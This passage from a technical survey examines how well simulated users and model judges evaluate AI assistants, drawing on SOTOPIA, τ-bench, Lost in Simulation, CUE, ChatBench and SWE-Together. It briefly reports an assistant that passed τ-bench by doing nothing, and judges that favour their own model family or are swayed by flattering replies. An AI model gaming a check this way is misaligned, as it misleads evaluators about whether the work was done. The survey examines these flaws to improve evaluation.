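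Giving the model a persona raised the agreement. Li, Li and colleagues used four personas, such as an expert or someone who wants clear explanations, and assigned them in the proportions found in a survey of the participants. With the expert persona, the correlation for helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 0.76. It was 0.68 when they made 80% of the simulated users experts, a larger share than the survey supported. An evaluator without such a survey would have to guess the proportions.

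A more basic weakness of this design is that a simulated user that loses track of its goal can no longer judge whether the goal was met. The traveller who forgets the $100 limit and accepts a $130 change will report success. The score is then wrong, and the report that should reveal the mistake comes from the same model that made it.

### When a separate judge reads the conversation

A separate judge had no part in the conversation, and its prompt can restate the private goal in full, so it can notice that the simulated user gave something away. It can also see evidence that the simulated user lacked, accept any of several good results, and quote the line that decided its verdict. This design is probably the most useful of the three for goals that need interpretation but leave some trace in the text.

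*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of scoring private goals this way. Two characters meet in a scene, and neither can see the other's goal. For example, one wants to buy an antique chair for $80 and the other wants to sell it for $90. GPT-4 then reads the episode and scores each character on seven dimensions, including goal completion (from 0 to 10), keeping secrets, following social rules, gaining knowledge and preserving the relationship.

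To test the scoring, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 episodes on the same scales. The workers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.503). GPT-4's scores were closest to theirs on goal completion, financial benefit and relationships, and Zhou and colleagues consider it a usable proxy on those scales. It did much worse elsewhere. For characters played by models, its correlation with human scores was 0.33 for both knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 for secrets. A price is easy to find in a transcript, whereas deciding whether a character hinted at a secret takes more inference. In the traveller's case, this suggests that a judge's answer to "Was the increase $100 or less?" deserves more trust than its answer to "Did the assistant pressure the traveller?"

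*SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up that trains models on GPT-4's ratings, explains that the overall score is the average of the seven dimensions. Goal completion can therefore change the overall score by at most 10/7, or about 1.4 points. A character that scored 0 on its goal and the maximum on everything else would still get 4.3 out of a possible 5.7. Readers have to look at the goal completion score alone to know whether a character met its goal.

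An assistant's good manner can also mislead a judge. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *EMPA*, a test of emotional support over long conversations, by splitting the work between several models. One plays the user, another judges, and a third, the director, decides whether to continue, release more of the user's memories or stop. They warn that one model doing all these jobs may stay consistent with itself and miss that the assistant is drifting away from what the user needs.

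The judge in EMPA doesn't give a score. It marks progress or regress on three needs (understanding the problem, emotional comfort and readiness to act), and has to cite evidence from the conversation for each mark. A fixed formula then does the scoring. If $P_t$ is the user's remaining need along the three dimensions and $v_t$ is the effect of the assistant's reply, the credit for that turn is

$$\Delta E_t = v_t \cdot \frac{-P_t}{\lVert P_t \rVert}$$

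A user who understands the problem but badly needs comfort and some help to act might have $P_t = (0, -4, -3)$. The ideal direction is then $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. A comforting reply with effect $(0, 2, 0)$ scores 1.6. An equally strong analysis of the problem, with effect $(2, 0, 0)$, scores 0 because the user didn't need it.

In one test, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues replaced 98 replies with flattering or formulaic ones. The full method lowered the score in 81.6% of cases. A version that kept the judge's checklist but combined the marks in a weighted sum lowered it in 85.9%, so the checklist was enough to detect flattery without the geometry. A baseline without a checklist lowered the score in only 25.5% of cases and raised it on average. The paper describes that baseline both as a model judging directly and as a measure of a reply's strength alone, so it may not represent an ordinary judge.

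The formula mattered more in a second test, which left 251 replies unchanged but reversed some of the user's priorities. A reply that had suited the old priorities should now score lower. The full method lowered the score in 72.5% of cases, the simple sum in 46.2% and the baseline in 29.1%.

### When a program inspects the result

An assistant can't pass an end-state check by being polite or claiming success. If it says it has moved a traveller's flight but hasn't, the booking record will still show the original flight. The check also takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

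Bodhwani and colleagues show how much this can matter by weakening an assistant through settings such as its step limit and reply length. The success rate under the end-state check fell from 66% to 5%, but satisfaction ratings barely moved. A separate judge that could see the tool calls detected part of the decline, with its score falling from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. One conversation that broke off in the middle of the task scored 0 on the check, but people rated it 4.6 out of 7, higher than any other weakened version.

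The check can assess only what the system records and what the check's writer foresaw. The audits of τ-bench described earlier found wrong answer keys and an assistant that passed by doing nothing. A bookings table doesn't record whether the user consented, or whether the assistant was courteous and explained things honestly. Some tasks have no end state to inspect, or only a loosely defined one. For example, a program can confirm that a letter exists, but not that its tone suits the person who asked for it.

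### What to ask and what to show

The wording of a question determines the kind of answer it gets. Asking "Are you satisfied with the assistant?" invites a judgment of the assistant's manner, while "Does the new booking arrive on Tuesday before 12:00 local time?" can be answered by checking the record.

Questions that ask for a comparison need particular care when a model answers them. *IQA-EVAL* asks how helpful the assistant was "compared to not having access". For TextBabbage, one of the weaker assistants, people answered 3.84 on average and GPT-4 answered 2.30. Li, Li and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower rating to the assistant's inaccurate and repetitive replies. But GPT-4 got 83% of the questions right in those conversations, while people got 52%, so it probably needed less help. GPT-3.5 got 47% right and gave a rating of 3.87, almost the same as people's. Claude got 53% right but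 gave a rating of 3.03, which fits the pattern less well, so the models' strictness must also matter.

A yes-or-no question for each goal element suits the traveller's case. It leaves less room for a judge's overall leniency, and a person can check each answer against the record. The judge should also be able to answer "cannot tell". In the example with the undisclosed connection, a judge that has only the messages would be guessing if it had to choose yes or no. Averaging the answers isn't enough, because four out of five looks like a good score even when the missing element is a hard constraint.

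Scales make sense when a goal can be partly met. If the two people in *SOTOPIA* settle on $85 for the chair, each has got part of what they wanted. A yes-or-no verdict would mark both of them as failing, the same as if the sale had fallen through.

A scale needs a description of each point. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a separate judge compares assistants' replies, and a simulated user rates four states from 1 to 5 after each turn: progress towards its goal, emotional fit, how easy the replies are to follow, and whether the style of conversation suits it. When the points had no descriptions, many simulated users never changed their first ratings. All four ratings stayed the same in 8.2% of longer sessions for the best model and 82.0% for the worst. With a description of the behaviour behind each number and an instruction to find evidence before rating, the figure was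 at most 5.7%. Hong and colleagues tested the two scales on different models, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the wording.

Asking about the four states separately was useful. In conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 that the simulated user abandoned, the average score was 3.53 for ease of following but 1.55 for progress. A single question about satisfaction would not have shown that the explanations were clear but failed to help. Hong and colleagues also found that all four scores fell when the simulated user showed displeasure, such as by asking for a new answer. They warn against treating this as proof that the states match what people feel, because the same model produced both the scores and the behaviour.

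Whoever decides whether the assistant met the goal should see the tool results. Bodhwani and colleagues instructed the same models to rate conversations in two roles. As a shopper, a model saw neither the tool calls nor the task, and rated how the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it saw both, and rated whether the assistant had followed policy and solved the problem.

| Instructions | Failure rate among approved conversations | Failure rate among all conversations | AUC |
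|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, without tool calls or task | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor, with tool calls and task | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

AUC is the chance that a successful conversation gets a higher rating than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence, but the two sets of instructions also contained different questions. A fairer test would give a model the supervisor's question but not the tool results.

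Even the supervisor approved many failures, and its advantage was not always this large. In another comparison, which included both sets of instructions, the failure rate among approved conversations ranged from 47.6% to 59.5%. A judge with the tool results may still miss the second leg in the booking, or take a friendly closing message as confirmation that nothing went wrong.

The judge should rate how the conversation felt to the traveller before it learns about the undisclosed connection, using only the messages, or leave that question to the simulated user. A judge that knows about the connection can't easily rate the experience of a traveller who doesn't.

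In the traveller example, a program should check what the system records: the arrival time, total price, seats, number of legs and text of the email. A separate judge with the messages and tool results should decide what the program can't, such as whether the traveller agreed to a connection and whether the assistant described the booking truthfully. The simulated user's rating of the experience should be recorded separately and shouldn't turn a failure into a success.

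### One model in several roles

Using one strong model for every role is convenient, but each overlap between roles can distort the verdict in a different way. A judge may give higher scores to an assistant from its own model family. Bodhwani and colleagues put this difference at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily reverse the order of two similar assistants.

When the simulated user and the judge are the same model, they are likely to misread the goal in the same way. If the model treats "avoid a connection" as a mild preference, the simulated traveller won't object to a second leg and the judge won't mark the assistant down for it. Two different models might interpret the goal differently.

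*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), which tests 17 assistants in longer conversations, shows how hard it is to keep the simulated user, judge and assistant separate in practice. Its rules require the three to come from different model families, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is the simulated user, the main judge and one of the 17 assistants. As safeguards, the simulated user doesn't see the scoring criteria, and the researchers repeat the judging with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But that model is also one of the 17, so it too may favour its own responses.

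Telling a model to be impartial barely changes its ratings. When Li, Li and colleagues added such an instruction to *IQA-EVAL*, GPT-4's average helpfulness ratings for the three assistants changed by at most 0.17 points. They took this as a sign that the bias was limited, but it could equally mean that the instruction didn't work. Averaging several models' ratings of the same conversations had a much larger effect, raising TextBabbage's score from 2.30 to 3.70, close to the 3.84 that people gave.

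An evaluator can run a similar check on any set of saved conversations by having a judge from another model family score them again. This takes little work because no new conversations are needed, and any change in the scores must come from the judge. Replacing the simulated user takes more work because the assistant must hold every conversation again. If each judge ranks its own family's assistant higher than the other judge does, a person should read the conversations on which they disagree.

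## Testing whether the simulated user behaves like people

Researchers can compare a simulated user with people in two ways. To test behavioural fidelity, they compare how long the user's messages are, how much the messages reveal, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. To test outcome calibration, they compare only the assistant's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people.

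The two tests can disagree. Suppose one simulated traveller writes stiff, complete sentences but mentions the $100 limit only when a price comes up, as many people would. Another types "need to move my flight" in lower case and then lists every constraint at once. The second sounds more like a person, but the assistant's success rate with the first may well be closer to its rate with real travellers.

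### Measuring the difference in outcomes

Comparing the assistant's overall success rate with people to its rate with simulated users can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. With people, the assistant succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. With simulated users, it succeeds on 60% of both. The average is 60% in each case, even though the success rate with simulated users is 20 points too low on easy tasks and 20 points too high on hard ones.

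Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by making the comparison separately at each level of difficulty:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N} \left| \hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b) \right|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of tasks at difficulty level $b$, $B$ is the number of levels and $N$ is the total number of tasks. The two $\hat p$ terms are the assistant's success rates at level $b$ with simulated users and with people. In the example, ECE is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.20$. A perfect match would give 0, which is unrealistic because even two groups of people get slightly different results by chance.

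### 451 people in the customer's role

The largest comparison on τ-bench, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, involved 451 people and 31 language models. The people came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read a customer's private instructions, chatted with the assistant in that role and ended the conversation when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The assistant was GPT-5.2 for both people and models.

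The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions, mostly by counting words and patterns in the user's messages:

| Dimension | What they counted | An example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, bare acknowledgments | 29.0% of people's turns had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | People gave 2.6 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn, and UserLM gave 4.8 |
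| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, pushback | People expressed uncertainty in 7.3% of turns, and GPT-4o in 14.6% |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | People changed approach in 8.4% of turns, and GPT-4o in 19.1% |

GPT-4o was also more polite than people. It used "please", "thanks" or a similar word in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% of theirs. In one shop task, the assistant asked for a name and postcode. The person wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the return. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

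A person and GPT-4o, each acting as the user in an airline task, reacted differently when the assistant pulled up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking it wanted and asked the assistant to go ahead and add three bags to a trip on a different route.

To turn each count into a score, the researchers used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, where $M$ is the model's figure and $H$ is the human one:

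$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Identical figures score 100. GPT-4o scores $2 \times 1.0 / 30.0 \times 100 = 6.7$ for short turns and $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100 = 47.6$ for polite turns. A dimension's score is the average of the scores for all its counts.

The error-reaction dimension is the least trustworthy. The researchers counted angry words and changes of plan in every turn, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. They acknowledge that this measures how common such language is, not how users respond to a particular failure. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose, flagging the turns in which the assistant made an error and then comparing only the user's next message.

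The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the user than with people. The researchers conclude that simulated users put the assistant in an "easy mode" by volunteering information, going along with errors and never losing patience.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of any one habit. As described earlier, Jain and Sandhu found that early disclosure made little difference to a strong assistant's success, which gives some reason to doubt that volunteered information is the main cause. Models may also follow a page of written instructions more accurately than people do. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify conversations in which a participant had played the role badly, and removed them. This probably raised the human success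 rate, so the gap might have been larger without this filtering.

The four models trained to imitate people or simulate users, including UserLM, all produced success rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task, not to greater realism.

### One score for six things

The study combines its results in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four are the behavioural dimensions. The fifth is ECE turned upside down, $(1 - \text{ECE}) \times 100$, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of the assistant match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulated user, had an ECE of 0.119, which becomes 88.1. Its index is

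$$\frac{45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3}{6} = 76.0$$

The lowest number here, 45.1, is for communication style. When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another in the same way, the index was 92.7 and the ECE was 0.081.

The index is a poor guide for anyone who mainly wants the right success rate, because calibration barely affects it:

| Model playing the user | User-Sim Index | ECE |
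|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores of the 31 models, yet its success rates match people's as closely as one group of people matches another. GPT-5.1 has the best score of any model for error reaction, but its calibration error (ECE) is more than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That 0.091 difference in ECE changes the index by only 1.5 points, while style scores range from 22 to 61. The researchers recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

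The index was fairly stable when five of the simulated users were rerun with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. The only two that changed places in the ranking had been 0.3 points apart. This check included no new conversations with people, so it can't show whether calibration also carries over to another assistant.

### A prompt that asked for human behaviour

To make GPT-5-mini less polite and less forthcoming, the researchers wrote a new prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks, half from the airline and half from the shop.

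| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| ECE | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

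The prompt fixed some of the behaviors it mentioned but made other behaviors worse. Uncertainty, which had been close to people's level, doubled. Emotion fell by half, although the prompt had asked for it. For an evaluator, the most worrying result is that the success rates moved further from people's even though politeness and early disclosure both improved. This was one prompt for one model on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work. But someone who adjusts a simulated user until it sounds right needs to check the success rate again afterwards.

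### Which people?

All participants in that study lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. *Lost in Simulation*, the four-country study with GPT-4o as the assistant, looks at how much the answer depends on who the people are. Its researchers removed names and personality cues from the 18 shop tasks, and each participant completed four. Most groups had about 40 people.

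In the United States, the study recruited White participants who said their everyday English was mostly Standard American English (SAE), and Black participants who said theirs was mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated user was also GPT-4o, and the assistant succeeded with it 50.0% of the time. The table gives ECE in percentage points, so 15.1 here corresponds to 0.151 in the other study.

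| Participants | Assistant's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the assistant succeeded with 50.6% of SAE speakers' tasks and 39.4% of AAVE speakers'. The difference remained clear after statistical adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with odds of success about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 percentage points, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that group. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

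The simulated user's 50.0% is therefore almost exactly right for SAE speakers and more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. An evaluator who saw only the simulated result couldn't tell that the assistant served AAVE speakers worse. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to dialect, because the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other, unmeasured ways.

The ECE figures in the table partly repeat the success rates. If the average success rates differ by ten points, ECE can't be much below ten, however well the simulated user reproduces the differences between tasks. Differences of two or three points between groups mean little with 18 tasks.

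The researchers also gave the simulated user a typical first name and a home city from each country, but this evidently didn't make it consistently more like the people who live there. ECE improved by 7.9 points for India, hardly changed for Nigeria and worsened by 8.6 points for Kenya.

### Hard tasks and noisy sorting

*Lost in Simulation* also reports that simulated users underestimate the assistant on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The researchers first ran each task five times with a simulated user and grouped the tasks by success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, with three tasks at each level.

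Two levels stood out among participants in the United States. At the 0% level, the assistant succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. At the 60% level, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Giving the two levels equal weight, the calibration error is

$$\frac{|0 - 30.8| + |60 - 39.0|}{2} = \frac{30.8 + 21.0}{2} = 25.9$$

Some of this pattern comes from sorting tasks by their results in only five runs. A task that the assistant solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). It is then placed in the 0% level, where any later success makes the simulated rate look like an underestimate. The same five runs determine both the level and the simulated success rate, so chance errors in them don't average out within a level.

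A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the simulated user matches people perfectly, and the tasks' true success rates range evenly from 0% to 100%. If a task succeeded $k$ times in five runs, its expected success rate in new conversations is $(k + 1)/7$:

| Simulated successes | Simulated rate | Expected rate with people | Measured rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14.3% | 30.8% |
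| 1 of 5 | 20% | 28.6% | |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 42.9% | |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57.1% | 39.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 71.4% | |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 85.7% | |

Even this perfect simulated user would have an ECE of 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that the study measured. Sorting noise would explain nearly half of the gap at the 0% level, and could explain most of it if the tasks were easier. If true success rates averaged two thirds, which is close to GPT-4o's rate on the full set of shop tasks, the expected rate at the bottom level could be as high as 25%. The effect is smaller if most tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail. Noise doesn't explain much of the gap at the 60% level in any of these cases, though that result is based on only three tasks.

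Another result in the study fits this reading. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 changed level. They take this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the same assumption of evenly spread success rates, about 11 of the 18 tasks would change level in a second set of five runs even if the prompt stayed the same.

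This criticism does not affect the comparison between SAE and AAVE speakers, because both groups did the same tasks at the same levels. An evaluator can avoid the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* comes close to this by defining difficulty as the average success rate over all 31 simulated users.

Simulated users made the assistant look better than it is overall in both studies, despite the underestimate on hard tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, success was 50.0% with the simulated user and 45.2% with people in the United States. If all six levels count equally, the published figures imply that the simulated user overestimated success at every level except the lowest, where the simulated rate was 0% and so could not be too high. The average gap of 4.8 points is small compared with the effect of minor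 changes to the simulated user's prompt, which moved its success rate between 46.7% and 55.6%.

### Who causes the failures

An assistant can fail as often with simulated users as with people, but for different reasons. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. The assistant alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's own mistakes and might never learn that it handles confused customers badly.

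The share of failures that people cause is uncertain. *CUEing User Simulators* reanalysed conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, using a language model to assign blame, and attributed only 21% of the human failures to the user. The assistant in those conversations was stronger, which should increase the user's share of failures. The low figure more likely comes from the different ways of assigning blame and the removal of badly played roles before the analysis.

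A paid participant who skims a paragraph about a keyboard and a thermostat may forget the thermostat, while a customer who owns the thermostat probably won't. Some of the human error in these studies therefore comes from role-playing, and a simulated user that reproduced it perfectly would behave like a research participant but not necessarily like a customer. Real customers also have moods and distractions that participants lack, so they can make errors that participants don't.

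### More natural, but less accurate

*CUEing User Simulators*, from October 2026, directly tests whether a more natural simulated user gives a more accurate success rate. Its method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent the person's behaviour and style. A small model translates the numbers into up to 15 written commands, which the builder adds to the simulated user's prompt along with eight examples from similar sessions. To train CUE, the researchers contrasted what people had written with what four language models wrote at the same point in the conversation. The training used no information about whether the assistant succeeded.

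They compared CUE with other methods on 483 of the human conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, again with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. For each conversation, the simulated user attempted the same task as the person, and most methods gave it a profile drawn from that person's conversation. A judge model then read both conversations and had to pick the human one. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite simulating the user. PPol automatically searches for a program that writes realistic user profiles, and RealUserSim is the profile method described earlier, here without its quotations.

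| Simulated user | Distance from chance in the judge's test | Assistant's success rate | Failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 61% | 21% |
| Plain prompt | 0.38 | 40% | 9% |
| PPol | 0.17 | 27% | 88% |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 29% | 83% |
| CUE | 0.14 | 73% | 16% |

A distance of 0 means the judge picked the simulated user as often as the person, and 0.5 means the judge could always tell them apart. PPol made the simulated user much harder to recognise than the plain prompt did, but the assistant's success rate moved further from its rate with people, and most of the failures became the user's fault. CUE did well on both recognisability and success rate. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, the judge nearly always recognised the plainly prompted version, while CUE's was far more convincing, and the assistant's success rate was 70% with both.

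The plain prompt's results also suggest that simulated users don't always make the test easier. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the assistant's success rate was nine points above the human rate, but with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite it was 21 points below. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from the score.

Matching the average is also easier than matching individual conversations. The researchers checked whether the assistant succeeded with the simulated user in the same cases where it had succeeded with the person. The best agreement, again from CUE with Gemini, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the same person might not get the same result twice.

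The same pattern appears in document writing, where the researchers used conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected. A judge model scored both the interaction and the finished document from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, RealUserSim's interaction scores differed from those of the matching human conversations by 1.39 points on average, within the range for two people doing the same task. Its document scores differed by 5.80 points. CUE reduced this difference to 2.21 points, but two people's document scores differ by only 0.85 to 1.48.

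Tests of style can also miss differences in decisions. A simulated user could match real customers on length, politeness and disclosure and still accept an offer that a real customer would refuse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that the user in τ-bench can't decline its goal, because its instructions make it willing. The paper compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and finds the distortion concentrated among people who ended up not buying.

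### Training on people who did the same task

Fidelity and calibration sometimes improve together. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, and had them look for the answers by chatting with an assistant. Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The published data contain 7,336 conversations about 396 questions, with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant.

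People got different results from the assistants than a normal benchmark would suggest. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the assistants answered alone, but the difference fell to nine points when people used them, or five if the people had first tried the question themselves. In more than 300 conversations, a person ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. The person had usually asked something related but different, often leaving out a fact that the problem needed.

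Chang and colleagues then built a simulated user from GPT-4o. It reads the question, writes a first message, and after each reply either asks something else or gives its answer. One version had only a prompt. For the other, they trained the model on the human conversations about 237 of the questions. They tested both on the remaining 159 questions by comparing the accuracy on each question with the accuracy that people reached:

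| How they predicted people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompted simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The prompted simulated user's results correlated less well with people's than the results from letting the assistant answer alone. The simulated user greatly overestimated how well people would do, and it was always right on far too many questions. Training reduced that error and brought the wording of the first message closer to people's. With Llama, however, the trained user's correlation was only slightly better than that of the assistant answering alone, which takes very little compute.

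The improvement probably came from training on data from people doing the same kind of task with the same two assistants. The profiles in RealUserSim come from general chats with ChatGPT. A model can learn from those chats how people write, but not how often they misstate a mathematics problem or get stuck returning a parcel. The drawback of training on task-specific data is that someone must first collect conversations with people. Chang and colleagues found that the training carries over to new questions within a task, but they didn't test it on a new assistant.

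*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a trained simulated user with an ECE of 0.069 on τ-bench, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. That is slightly below the 0.081 that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found between groups of people. If the two studies are comparable, this is about the best calibration a study of this size can detect, and a lower ECE would not show much.

### When people can't tell the difference

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, to check the simulated user in a benchmark for coding assistants. The benchmark has 109 tasks built from recorded sessions between programmers and their assistants. The simulated user has information about what the original programmer wanted and when that person stepped in. After each of the assistant's turns, it stays silent by default but can send a message, such as a question, a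 correction or a new requirement.

Four people saw pairs of conversations, one with the real programmer and one with the simulated user, and had to choose the real one. In 312 judgments on 156 pairs, they chose the simulated user 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Since the interval includes 50%, Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judges could not reliably tell the two apart.

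The result is good, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. The interval includes 41%, which would mean judges correctly identified the real programmer 59% of the time. Its width matches a calculation that treats all 312 judgments as independent, although each pair received two judgments on average and all the pairs came from 52 tasks. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger. The study failed to detect a difference with four judges, which is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small.

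Passing a Turing test shows that the simulated user has no obvious giveaways, at least to those judges in that kind of conversation. This matters because an assistant might respond differently to a user who writes like a machine. The simulated user had an advantage in this case because it followed the aims and timing of a real person's messages instead of inventing its own.

But the judges didn't check whether the simulated user asked for everything the programmer wanted. Wu, Zhao and colleagues measured this separately, with a score that gives some requests more weight than others. For six of the seven assistants they tested, the simulated user conveyed 72% to 74% of the original requests. So it passed as a person but left out about a quarter of the requests. If the simulated user in the traveller's case left out the $100 limit, the conversation could still look natural, but the verdict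 would be wrong.

A judge who compares conversations in pairs also can't tell whether the simulated users are all alike. Each of 500 simulated travellers might seem plausible even if all of them are patient, fluent and good at remembering booking references. The assistant would then never be tested on a customer who loses the reference and gives up.

The test also doesn't measure the assistant's success rate with real users. The original programmers didn't repeat their tasks with the seven assistants, so nobody knows whether the scores in *SWE-Together* match what those programmers would have achieved. To find out, people would have to work on a sample of the same tasks with the same assistants.

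## Testing whether the verdict matches human judgment

A simulated user that passes for a person may still lead to a verdict that people would dispute. Researchers therefore need to test separately for verdict agreement, which is how closely the verdicts from simulated conversations match those of human users. The result depends heavily on whether they compare single conversations, groups of conversations or whole assistants.

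### Three levels of agreement

For single conversations, researchers check whether a simulated traveller's conversation gets the same rating that a real traveller gave after making the same request. For groups of conversations, such as all the hard requests that one assistant handled, they average the ratings before comparing them. For whole assistants, they compare each assistant's average rating from people with its average from simulated users.

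The usual measure is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. For $n$ items without ties, Spearman's $\rho$ is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1. Kendall's $\tau$ uses the same range but looks at pairs. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two neighbours out of four assistants swap places, $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is $5/6 - 1/6 = 0.67$, so a $\tau$ of 0.67 is a better result than it may look to someone used to $\rho$.

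Averaging ratings over more conversations raises the correlation between simulated and human ratings, even if the simulated user stays the same. Suppose the true quality of assistants varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck and taste add a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points to every rating, whether it comes from a person or a simulation. The expected Pearson correlation between averages over $m$ conversations is then $1/(1 + 4/m)$. This is 0.20 for single conversations, 0.81 for averages of 17 and 0.93 for averages of 50. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations each data point represents.

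A perfect rank correlation can also hide badly inflated scores:

| Assistant | Rating from people | Rating from simulated users | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 8.2 | +2.2 |
| B | 6.5 | 8.4 | +1.9 |
| C | 7.0 | 8.7 | +1.7 |
| D | 7.5 | 8.9 | +1.4 |

The order is the same in both columns, so $\rho$ and $\tau$ are both 1, but the mean error is 1.8 points. A company that released every assistant with a score of at least 8 would release all four based on the simulated ratings and none based on the human ones. The gap between the best and worst assistants is also smaller in the simulated ratings, at 0.7 points instead of 1.5.

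### SimulatorArena

*SimulatorArena* is the most detailed test of whether simulated users' verdicts agree with people's. Dou and colleagues collected 450 conversations for it about mathematics problems and 459 about writing a document. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, picked a problem or topic that interested them and worked on it with one of nine assistants, assigned at random. Those writing a document first answered at least six questions about what they wanted to write, so that they started with some ideas of their own.

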